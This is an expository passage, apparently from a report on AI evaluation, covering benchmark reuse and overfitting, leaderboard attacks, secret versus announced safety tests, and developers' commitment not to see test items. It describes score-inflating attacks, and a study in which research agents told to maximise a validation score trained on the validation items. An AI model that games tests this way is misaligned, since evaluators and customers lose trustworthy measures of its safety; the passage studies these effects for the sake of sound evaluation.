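Each set the attacker keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. In the majority vote, these small advantages add up and the random errors tend to cancel. With 1,000 questions, the final score is about 57% after 100 submissions and about 71% after 1,000. The luckiest of 1,000 random sets would score only about 55%. The attacker has learned nothing about the subject and would get about 50% on new questions.

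In the competitions Blum and Hardt had in mind, participants could see the questions but not the answers. An AI developer may see neither but can still carry out the attack. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) uses two language models and a large number of "routers", each of which applies a fixed random rule to decide which model answers a given prompt. The attacker submits the routers, keeps the rules that score well, and builds a final router that follows the majority of those rules on each prompt.

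### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows, with scores arranged so that higher is better:

1. Choose a margin, such as 1 point.
2. Score each new model on the hidden items without revealing the result.
3. If the score beats the best score reported so far by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it as the new best.
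4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

If the best reported score is 80, models that score 60 and 80.7 both get the reply "80", while a model that scores 81.6 gets "82". The random-answer attack now fails because the attacker cannot tell which unsuccessful submissions were slightly better than chance.

The proof counts the possible histories of replies. With a margin of 1 point, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many models the developer submits. The times of these rises and the new scores determine the whole history, so relatively few histories are possible. The bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies to all the models that could appear in any of them. The resulting error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

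The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the proven error bound is more than 35 points, even with the best choice of margin. But the Ladder did much better in an experiment with 4,000 hidden labels. Blum and Hardt used a majority-vote attack adapted to it, and the reported score stayed within the range that luck would produce among random submissions. The original attack badly inflated exact scores.

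The experiment used a variant that calculates the margin from the test results. The new model must improve on the previous best by at least the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between their results, divided by √n, where n is the number of test items. If two models with nearly equal scores get different results on 10% of 4,000 items, the margin is about 0.5 points.

The Ladder's main drawback is that developers do not learn about small improvements. To test how much this matters, Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition through the Ladder. Only a few of the top ten entries changed places, and the differences between the two rankings were not statistically significant. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the rerun shows only that the Ladder did little harm there. The evidence that it helps comes from the artificial attack.

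A participant with several accounts can get around the limit on feedback, because each account has its own record to beat. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), with M accounts, the number of test items that is enough to guarantee an error of at most ε grows in proportion to M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. An evaluator who uses the Ladder therefore needs to know who made each submission.

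### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose another remedy, which adds random noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, needs training data that the developer can see and hidden data from the same source:

1. The developer submits a model.
2. The algorithm compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the hidden data.
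3. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms only that they are close.
4. If they are far apart, it returns a score with random noise added.

The developer learns almost nothing about the hidden data as long as its models do as well on it as on the training data. When a model has overfitted, the noise keeps the developer from working out the model's results on particular hidden items. This relies on the theory of *differential privacy*. A method is differentially private if changing any one item in its data would barely change the probability of any output.

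With n hidden items, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, provided the developer overfits at most on the order of n² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a drawback and proposes an alternative. The limit matters most when many of the submitted models are overfitted, as they would be if the developer were attacking the test.

The evaluator could apply Thresholdout to the 500 prompts by releasing 100 and keeping 400, as suggested earlier. But at a refusal rate of 86%, the two scores would often differ by 4 points by chance, and occasionally by 8. The threshold would have to be about 8 points to avoid frequent false alarms, and the evaluator would then miss any smaller amount of overfitting.

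Dwork and colleagues also show how to account for feedback by counting its bits. A developer that has received b bits can have seen at most 2ᵇ different feedback histories, each of which leads to a particular final model. Ten yes-or-no answers therefore allow at most 1,024 final models, so the margin for 1,000 items is 7.3 points, the same as for 1,000 models fixed in advance. A hundred such answers would widen the margin to 19 points. An evaluator who gives one verdict before each release will take years to use up a test of this size, but an automated training process that receives a verdict every hour could use it up in days.

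### What happened in real competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, deals with reuse by dividing the test into two parts. Participants receive all the test items without the answers and do not know which part each item belongs to. During the competition, a public leaderboard ranks teams by their scores on one part. When the competition ends, a private leaderboard based on the other part decides the winner. Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit. Participants may still overfit to the public part, but doing so does not help them in the final ranking.

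This arrangement lets researchers measure overfitting by comparing each submission's two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) did so for 120 competitions and found much less overfitting than the theory allows. In competitions scored by accuracy, even the best submissions typically had public scores less than 1 percentage point too high.

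The exceptions had unusual tests. One had only 90 public items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from just seven people. In a third, the organisers had not split the items at random. Roelofs and colleagues also found that in many competitions the gaps were larger than chance would explain, especially for the top submissions, so some overfitting had probably occurred, though too little to matter much.

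Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for about ten years, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was lower on the new images than on the original ones, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

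The newer models lost less accuracy than the older ones. If the drops came from overfitting to the old images, the newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models barely changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and could almost exactly recover the old ImageNet scores by selecting the easiest new images. Their comparison would not detect inflation that affected every model equally, but it shows that a decade of progress did not consist mostly of overfitting.

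One possible explanation for so little overfitting, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Another is that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly, which leaves little room for information about particular test items.

### Newer evidence, including language models

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the second explanation with AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude trained a series of models on each of eight tasks, including language modelling and image recognition. It received only a score for each model on hidden validation data. The models did about as well on further data that the agent never used. Another agent then tried to reproduce the results from the training data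 and a description at most 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This second agent came within 5% of the original score, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 cases.

Bertran and colleagues also replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model had beaten the previous best. The agents did at least as well as with full scores on all eight tasks, which suggests that the extra detail had helped them little. The researchers then gave agents the validation items themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unused data. The agents often got this advantage by training on the validation items, and it disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description.

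Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, more directly measured the effect of using the test to choose a model. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks, varying settings such as how much each batch of examples changes the weights. In each run they picked the best of 30 models twice, once using separate validation data and once using the test, and compared the two choices. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same model. On a paraphrase recognition task, it gained nothing in only 13% of runs.

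Choosing among 30 models with the test inflated scores, but usually only slightly. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model type and task, the average inflation was less than the standard deviation between repeated runs, and in the other four it was only slightly more. Training on the test items inflated scores much more. When Fregonara and colleagues did this, accuracy on those items rose to between 98.9% and 100%.

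Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may tune on the test if they disclose it, because rankings hardly change when everyone does it. This is less reassuring for release decisions, which often depend on whether a score reaches a fixed level rather than which model ranks first. The language models in the study were small, with at most 142 million parameters. Neither study tested whether a model could evade a safety test.

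The reassuring results also come mostly from tests with a single score. Developers of language models often receive separate scores for reasoning, translation and other tasks, and different users may weight these differently. A model that does not improve the overall score may still set a record under some weighting, so the evaluator has to report more information.

Allouah and Duchi prove that this can remove most of the Ladder's advantage. The next table shows how many items an evaluator needs in the worst case to keep the error below a fixed level as the number of submissions k increases. It leaves out constants and minor factors.

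| What the evaluator reports | Items needed | Increase when k goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores for models fixed in advance | log k | 2 times |
| Exact scores under adaptive reuse | k | 1,000 times |
| Noisy scores under adaptive reuse | √k | about 32 times |
| The best score so far, with one ranking | log k | 2 times |
| The best score so far, under any weighting of many criteria | √k | about 32 times |

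"Many" here means a number of criteria proportional to log k, so it need not be large. The √k requirement still holds even if the evaluator names only the best model under each weighting and gives no scores.

To see whether this matters on real tests, Allouah and Duchi used their routers to attack stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They split each benchmark into a part the attacker could query and a part it could not. When the attacker learned only of new records in the overall score, its final router came first on the queried part in an average of 49% of trials. When it received all the task scores for every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, the average rose to 95%. In either case, the final router never came first on the part the attacker could not query.

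The attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A margin like the Ladder's helps. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced the rate of false winners to 67% with task scores and 8% with overall scores. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but margins that were too large also kept real improvements from being reported and made the published scores less accurate.

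## Game theory: what an evaluator gains and loses by hiding the test

Game theory studies choices in which each party's best move depends on what the other will do. It applies here because an outside evaluator and a developer want different things, and the developer reacts to whatever the evaluator announces. Suppose the evaluator tells the developer that all 500 test prompts concern cyberattacks but keeps the prompts hidden. The developer cannot memorise them, but it can spend its whole safety budget on cyberattack risks and neglect chemical weapons.

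### The evaluation game

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), describe a game with three stages:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a rule for choosing which tasks to score. The choice of tasks may be random.
2. The developer reads both rules and trains a model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the model's score.

A "task" can be a whole kind of work, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks, with the score being the model's true average on that work. A developer can raise this score only by making the model better at the task, so the game doesn't involve contamination. The danger is that the developer neglects everything else. The evaluator wants the highest average score over all the tasks that matter, weighted by importance to society, but it doesn't know all of these tasks. The developer may know some that the evaluator has missed,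 but the developer cares only about the published score.

For example, suppose eight subjects matter equally and the evaluator has tests for four of them. Suppose also that a model's score on a subject is 100 times the square root of that subject's share of the safety training, so extra training on one subject helps less and less. If the evaluator announces its four subjects, the developer gives each a quarter of the training. The model scores 50 on those four and 0 on the others, an average of 25. If the evaluator keeps its subjects secret and the developer thinks all eight are equally likely to be tested, the developer gives each an eighth of the training, and the model scores about 35 on every one. Secrecy lowers the score on the tested subjects but raises the average over all eight.

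Truong and colleagues prove that every announced, fixed set of tasks has this weakness. Tasks outside the set do not affect the score, so the developer gains nothing by working on them. An evaluator that does not know every important task therefore cannot guarantee the best model by announcing a fixed set. The proof constructs a worst case by adding an important task on which the developer's chosen model does badly. In practice, abilities often overlap, so publishing the tasks may do less harm than in this worst case. For example, a model that learns to refuse help with cyberattacks may also refuse help with fraud.

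Under the proposed remedy, the evaluator draws one task at random from those it knows and scores only that one. The developer does not know which tasks the evaluator knows, so it trains for any task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

The developer in the example trains on all eight subjects only while it believes the evaluator might be able to test them all. If it learned that the evaluator had tests for only four, it would go back to training on those four, even if the evaluator chose among them at random. The extra coverage therefore depends on keeping the list of tests secret.

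This is in tension with Truong and colleagues' companion paper on private benchmarks, which advises evaluators to hide a test's content and publish its design. A developer who reads a detailed description of what a test measures also learns what it leaves out. The evaluator could announce a broad aim, such as resistance to misuse, without revealing how much of it the test covers, but then outsiders could not judge the coverage either.

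### What the developer believes

The random draw works well if the developer's beliefs about the test resemble society's priorities. Truong and colleagues prove that

max_θ u(θ) − u(θ_M) ≤ 4B · TV(µ, π̃)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- u(θ) is the average score of model θ over all tasks, weighted by importance, and θ_M is the model that the developer chooses. The left side is therefore the evaluator's loss compared with the best possible model.
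- µ gives each task's share of the total importance.
- π̃ gives the probability, in the developer's opinion, that each task will be the one drawn.
- TV is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum over all tasks of the absolute difference between µ and π̃. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no task in common.
- B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any single task.

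The developer's model is the best under π̃. If π̃ is close to µ, replacing one with the other barely changes any model's average, so the developer's model is also nearly the best under µ.

The bound can be far above the real loss. Suppose the developer in the example thinks that four of the subjects have a 17.5% chance each of coming up and the other four 7.5% each, when each deserves 12.5%. The total variation distance is 0.2 and B is 100 points, so the bound is 80 points. The actual loss is about 2.5 points. An average score cannot fall by more than B in any case, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below one quarter. (The constant is also larger than it needs to be, since a slightly tighter proof gives 2B instead of 4B.)

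### Testing every week

A score based on one random task is very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its score on a single random task does too. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. The previous section described how scores can leak the answers to individual questions. Here the developer learns which kinds of task tend to come up, which helps even if it never sees the same question twice.

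Truong and colleagues model this as a repeated game. The developer starts with beliefs that match µ, sees k tasks in each round, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After t rounds it has seen m = kt tasks, and the evaluator's loss is at most

4B · m/(m + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. The next table applies this formula to 1,000 tasks and weekly tests over a year.

| Tasks per week | Tasks seen after 52 weeks | m/(m + 1,000) | Upper bound on the loss | Standard deviation of the weekly score |
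|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 5% | 0.20B | 20 points |
| 5 | 260 | 21% | 0.83B | 9 points |
| 10 | 520 | 34% | 1.37B | 6 points |

After a year, the bound reaches 34% of its maximum of 4B with ten tasks a week and about 5% with one, but the single-task score has ten times the variance. These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. The evaluator can lose at most B, so the bound is uninformative once it reaches B. That happens after 34 weeks with ten tasks a week and after more than six years with one.

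The developer's learning does harm only because the evaluator's tests are unrepresentative. If the evaluator drew tasks in proportion to their importance, a developer that had worked out the pattern would train for exactly what society wanted. The evaluator can therefore also limit the harm by finding its blind spots, for instance through users' complaints, and adding tasks to cover them. If it replaces a share ρ of its task distribution each round, old observations become less useful, and the developer never has the equivalent of more than k/ρ useful ones. With k = 10 tasks a week and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 100 observations, which would keep m/(m + 1,000) from ever exceeding about 9%.

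An evaluator that corrects its test quickly can therefore reveal more of it. But adding tasks takes work. HELM, Stanford's large public set of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

### A simulation with MMLU-Pro

To simulate the game with more realistic tasks, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical model to reduce the differences between questions to eight underlying skills, then simulated a world of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 tasks. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills, with diminishing returns as in the example above.

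When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the four skills that the evaluator didn't know about, and publishing more of the 90 tasks did not help. With a secret random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of its own came close to the best possible model. Both the number of skills it knew about and the size of its sample mattered. A developer that knew no more than the evaluator added no coverage beyond the evaluator's own.

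In the repeated version, the loss grew with the number of tasks revealed in each round, and it peaked and then fell if the evaluator corrected its blind spots. Without correction, and with up to 32 tasks a round, the loss stayed within about 0.006, which is small compared with the simulated models' average scores, mostly between 0.25 and 0.55. A separate calculation of total losses over 200 rounds, with up to 64 tasks a round, implies an average loss of up to about 0.04 a round. Both figures are far below the theoretical bound.

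Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it did not closely match their simulation. With ρ = 0.01, the formula gave about 10 tasks, while the best number in the simulation was 3. With ρ = 0.1, the formula gave about 12 and the simulation 34. They point out that when ρ = 0.1, the total cost varies little over a wide range of task numbers, so the formula's error adds little to it.

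The developer in this simulation is a formula that maximises an expected score. The results show that the argument works under its own assumptions, including that the developer believes the evaluator might test anything the developer knows about. The paper acknowledges that real developers' beliefs are hard to measure.

### When announcing the test is better

In the evaluation game, the developer has a fixed amount of training effort, so secrecy changes only how the developer allocates it. A real developer also chooses how much effort to make, and a secret test may give it too little reason to make any.

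*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to speed traps. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police hide, drivers may slow down everywhere, but only if the chance of a fine is high enough. If it is too low, they speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their positions so that drivers at least slow down there.

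The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose 100 subjects matter and the evaluator can test ten. The developer loses 1 unit of payoff by making the model safe on a subject and L units by failing a test on one. If the evaluator announces the ten subjects, the developer fixes those ten as long as L is more than 1. If the evaluator draws ten in secret, each subject has a 10% chance of being tested, so the developer fixes all 100 if L is more than 10 and none if it is less. Compared with announcing the subjects, secrecy therefore raises the number fixed from ten to 100 when L is 20, but lowers it to zero when L is 5.

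Lazear concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and set a vaguer standard for more able ones. By analogy, a small company with few safety staff may need a list of what will be tested, while a large developer that stands to lose a product launch should face tests drawn in secret. Secrecy also works only if the evaluator can run enough tests or the consequences of failure are serious enough. In the example, doubling the number of subjects the evaluator can test would halve the penalty needed for secrecy to work.

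Some subjects may also cost more to fix than others. Under a secret draw, the developer then fixes every subject that costs less than a tenth of L to fix, so secrecy gets more subjects fixed than an announcement if more than ten of the 100 fall below that threshold. Which subjects get fixed also matters, and the evaluator can choose which ten to announce. If a few subjects, such as biological weapons, account for most of the possible harm, it could announce those and keep a random draw for the rest.

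### Uncertain rewards

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of keeping people guessing about a test back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which part of a subject the examiners would test, so that they would have to study all of it. *U.S. News* takes the opposite approach in its ranking of American law schools, publishing the weight it gives to each measure. Some schools have cut full-time enrollment to raise their median entrance score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

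In the model of Ederer and colleagues, an employer pays a worker for two tasks and wants the worker to balance them. The worker finds one task easier and concentrates on it if the pay for each task is known in advance. The employer can't correct this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because workers would pick the contract that pays more for the task they find easy.

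The employer's alternative is to toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the higher rate. Suppose a worker can produce 10 units of the easier task, each unit of the other task takes 10% more effort, and the employer pays only for the task the coin picks. A worker who does only the easier task gets paid for either 10 units or none, which averages 5. A worker who does equal amounts of both gets paid for about 4.8 units either way. Workers who dislike risk will choose the certain 4.8 units, which gives the employer the balance it wanted.

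The uncertainty has a price, because workers who dislike risk want higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues prove that announced weights are better in any of three situations:

- The employer already knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker is not averse enough to risk to do both tasks.
- The employer does not care enough about balance.

They also prove that the coin toss beats every announced scheme they consider in each of three cases: the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks, the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements contain little random error, or averaging over the two tasks would do little to reduce that error.

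AI developers often know better than evaluators which kinds of safety are easiest for them to achieve, which favours hiding the scoring weights. It is less clear how strongly developers dislike risk. A company that depends on one product launch may greatly fear a failed test, while one with several models ready may find the risk acceptable. Evaluators do not usually pay developers to accept uncertainty, so hiding the weights could have other drawbacks, such as developers declining to take part in voluntary tests.

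The comparison covers only pay that rises linearly with each measure. Ederer and colleagues accept that a more complicated announced contract could do better than the coin toss, but argue that workers would find it hard to understand. For a safety test, it might be enough to announce a simple rule, such as that a model's overall score is its lowest score on any subject. This rule rewards balance without secrecy, but it would not help with subjects that the evaluator cannot test.

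### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name *strategic classification*, in which people change their measured characteristics to get an algorithm to approve them for something, such as a loan or a university place. In the simplest models, these changes don't affect a person's real quality.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example that translates easily to model testing. Models score between 1 and 100, and those that score at least 50 without coaching deserve to pass. A developer can coach a model to score higher without making it safer, but each extra point costs a third of what a pass is worth, so coaching is worthwhile for up to two points. If the pass mark is 50, coaching gets undeserving models at 48 and 49 through. Raising the mark to 52 passes exactly the right models, but those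 at 50 and 51 need coaching to pass.

A random rule can be more efficient. Suppose a model passes with probability one third at 49, two thirds at 50, and for certain at 51 or more. An extra point then raises the chance of passing by at most a third, which is worth no more than the point costs, so nobody coaches. With one model at each score, the evaluator makes two thirds of an error on average, while coaching for the 52-point pass mark wasted the value of one pass. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the cost of coaching for those who deserve to pass. They prove that, under certain conditions on costs, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to coach.

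The evaluator publishes these probabilities, so the method depends on chance and not on a secret rule. But once nobody coaches, a plain pass mark of 50 would be more accurate, and developers who expect the evaluator to switch to it will start coaching again. The method therefore works only if the evaluator can commit to keeping it. Braverman and Garg suggest collecting noisier information instead, because it is easier to commit to not collecting information than to ignoring it afterwards. In some of their examples, this even makes the decisions more accurate. A weekly test with few tasks may therefore have a benefit besides slowing leakage, because its results are noisy.

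Keeping the rule secret can backfire. In the example, the pass mark of 52 works only because developers know about it. If the evaluator hides it and developers guess 50, they will not coach the deserving models that score 50 and 51, and those models will fail. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the increase in errors from hiding a rule that the decision-maker designed with gaming in mind. It gives a condition under which the price is positive, so that publishing the rule is the better policy. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, the price can also be negative, meaning that hiding the rule reduces errors. The survey also describes a scheme that releases information about the rule gradually, giving qualified people enough to pass but unqualified people too little to game it.

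Hiding the rule can also do more harm when decisions are repeated. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. The paper shows that secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weight on older rules, or by ten when γ = 0.9. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains why openness can help. People who want a favourable decision respond to the rule predictably, so a decision-maker can steer their response by revealing it. Against a purely adversarial opponent, however, a decision-maker does best to hide its random choices.

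The case for openness is stronger when people can respond by actually improving. In *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), a firm hires people using two characteristics, one that makes them more productive and one that is only correlated with productivity. If the firm reveals its rule, less able applicants copy the second characteristic, and it stops being informative. The firm can still gain, because applicants can then compete only on the characteristic that makes them productive. Less able applicants may invest so much in it that the average recruit is better than if the rule had stayed hidden, even if the firm can no longer tell more and less able applicants apart. This requires that the characteristic has a large effect on productivity and that more able applicants have only a small advantage in acquiring it.

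Suppose a safety test gives credit for refusing dangerous requests and also for the apologetic wording that careful models tend to use. If the evaluator reveals these criteria, every developer will copy the wording, and only real refusals will distinguish their models. But if the evaluator also reveals the prompts, developers can train their models to refuse those particular prompts. If the evaluator announces only that the test covers cyberattacks, and the prompts are varied enough, developers have little choice but to improve their models' behaviour on cyberattacks in general.

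### A simulated market

The models above have one evaluator and usually one test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, investors and 51 groups of consumers. The simulation ran for 40 monthly rounds, during which the number of benchmarks grew from four to 13. Each company had six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weighted them differently. Language models made the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator in one version, while every decision followed fixed rules in another.

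The researchers measured the gap between a company's published score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resembled what the benchmark tested. They compared a market with all benchmarks public to one with all of them private. Making the benchmarks private shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the decisions. In 50 runs with fixed rules, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks.

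The exceptions arose because Dave and colleagues gave the private version of each benchmark slightly different weights on the six abilities, to represent the ways in which hidden questions differ from public ones. In Clinical Reasoning, knowledge had 65% of the weight, and the private version moved some of that weight to reasoning. The companies were better at reasoning than at knowledge because they had invested more in it, since the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more. For instance, if a company scored 70 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, moving a tenth of the total weight from knowledge to reasoning would add 2 points to its score, but its model would be no more useful to a doctor.

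When the private benchmarks kept the public weights, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. When the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the fixed-rule runs, but the gap for Instruction Following still did.

In the fixed-rule runs, 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps came directly from the new scoring weights, and changes in how companies trained had no detectable effect on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy makes developers train more broadly, which is the main claim of the evaluation game. Dave and colleagues did not break down the language-model runs this way or tell the simulated companies to aim at the hidden weights, as a determined real company might.

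Simulating the companies' responses revealed effects that a calculation from their initial abilities would have missed. Applying the new weights to those abilities predicts the wrong direction of change on three benchmarks, because the companies became strong in reasoning only by responding to the public scores. Such simulations can suggest side effects to look for in real markets, but they can't show how large those effects are, because the researchers chose the benchmark weights and the consumers' needs themselves. When the researchers counted only the consumers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction.

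Dave and colleagues did not test whether any real private benchmark gives credit for the wrong ability. An evaluator could check its own benchmark by running the same models on the public and hidden questions to see whether models with particular strengths do unexpectedly well on the hidden ones.

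## Commitment: why a developer may want to be unable to see the test

By Good's theorem, free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff, provided that nobody else reacts to the agent having it. But if a developer's customers suspect that its trainers have seen the test, they may distrust the results and refuse to buy its models. The developer may then gain from a *commitment* not to look, meaning a binding restriction on its later choices that others can verify.

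### How information can hurt its holder

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter and can each sign a binding final offer. If the seller knows that the buyer cannot receive letters, she knows that her offer won't stop him from signing his own. If she signs too, the offers may conflict and prevent a sale, so she has to let him set the price. Being unable to receive letters helps the buyer only because the seller knows about it.

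*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses a standard example from economics, in which two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first firm produces 6. The second firm's best reply is 3, so it earns 9 and the first earns 18. The second firm could ignore what it saw and produce 4 as before, but it would then earn only 8. Since the first firm knows this, it can safely produce 6.

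Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player less information and a higher payoff, provided that nothing restricts how the information can change. This result is weaker than it sounds because they measure information as a single quantity, such as a number of bits, so a change can reduce the total while giving the player more of the information it needs. In their simulations of a game like the one above, where the second player had a noisy view of the first player's move, a slightly clearer view sometimes helped the second player and sometimes hurt it.

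### Selling a tested model

Suppose a customer, such as a hospital, faces the choice in the release example. After subtracting the price, it gains 10 by buying a safe model and loses 30 by buying an unsafe one. The hidden test is as accurate as before. The developer earns 5 from a sale whether the model is safe or not.

The customer will buy only if the model is at least 75% likely to be safe. If the customer can verify that the trainers never saw the test items, a pass raises that probability from 70% to about 95%, and the customer buys. If the trainers could have used the items to make any model pass, a pass is no evidence of safety, so the probability stays at 70% and the customer declines. The customer declines even if the trainers never looked at the items, because it cannot verify that they didn't.

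The developer is tempted to look at the test items only if its model fails, when it could train on them and take the test again. Suppose that retraining this way costs nothing, always produces a pass and never makes an unsafe model safe. The table shows the expected payoffs for each model, with the developer's first and the customer's second.

| What the developer does after a failed test | Customer buys models that pass | Customer declines |
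|---|---|---|
| Leaves the items sealed | 3.3, 5.4 | 0, 0 |
| Inspects the items and trains on them | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the customer does, the developer does at least as well by inspecting the items. The customer foresees this and declines to buy, so both get 0. If the developer could make inspection impossible, the customer would buy, and the developer would expect to earn 3.3. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 3.3 per model for a lock that the customer can verify.

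### Why a promise is not enough

A developer's promise not to look at the test doesn't help the customer judge whether the developer will cheat, because developers that intend to cheat would make the same promise. By keeping the promise, the developer loses nothing if the model passes but loses a sale worth 5 if it fails, and a customer who believes the promise will not notice if the developer breaks it.

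A promise can still work if enough developers are honest. In the example, the customer buys if it thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the developer would leave the items sealed after a failure. But dishonest developers then sell every model they make, while honest ones sell only the 66% that pass the first time.

Making retraining costly helps only a little. If retraining costs the developer 1 unit, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. The developer would always retrain after a failure if the customer always bought, and never would if the customer never bought. In equilibrium, the developer retrains after about 73% of failures and the customer buys one in five of the models that pass. The developer expects to earn 0.66, a fifth of what it would earn with a lock.

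*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) shows how a company can gain by letting its rival see that it has not read a report, rather than only promising not to read it. In the paper's example, a government agency that wants an internet connection publishes a report on its needs, and a small company and a large one bid for the contract. If the small company reads the report, it will invest in the right technology and bid low, so the large company also bids low, and the small company's payoff is 1. If the small company openly bids without reading the report, it has no reason to invest, so the large company bids high, and the small company's payoff is 2.

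This works only if the large company can see that the small one has not read the report, and the small one cannot change its mind. Otherwise the small company would do at least as well by secretly reading it, and the large company would expect it to. A developer likewise gains nothing from giving up access to a test if its customers cannot see that it has done so, or if it can quietly regain access after a failure.

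People seem to understand that ignorance can be an advantage. In a laboratory experiment, *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025), pairs of participants saw two possible games, and each participant chose whether to learn which one they would play. The other player was told of this choice before the game began. Some participants turned down the free information, and the results indicate they recognised that doing so could make the other player more cooperative. However, the experimenters reported each choice truthfully, so participants did not have to prove their ignorance, as a developer would, and proving it is the hard part.

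### Ways to bind the developer

One remedy is for a third party to hold the items. Schelling warns that this fails if the other side can bring the third party into the negotiation and persuade it to release the person who made the commitment. An evaluator that depends on one developer's fees may hand over the items when asked. An evaluator with many clients has more to lose by agreeing, because its reputation with the other clients is at stake. Schelling similarly argues that an insurer's threat to go to court is more believable than a private driver's because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases.

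Schelling adds that people can stake their reputation on a commitment only if others learn both what they promised and what they did. This suggests that the evaluator should publish every test attempt, including failures. In the example, a model that passes the first time is about 95% likely to be safe, while one that fails and then passes after training on the items is only about 21% likely to be. A customer who can tell them apart can buy the first and decline the second, so the developer gains nothing by looking at the items after a failure. But the evaluator must still hide the items before the first attempt, and the developer must not be able to pass off a retrained model as a new one.

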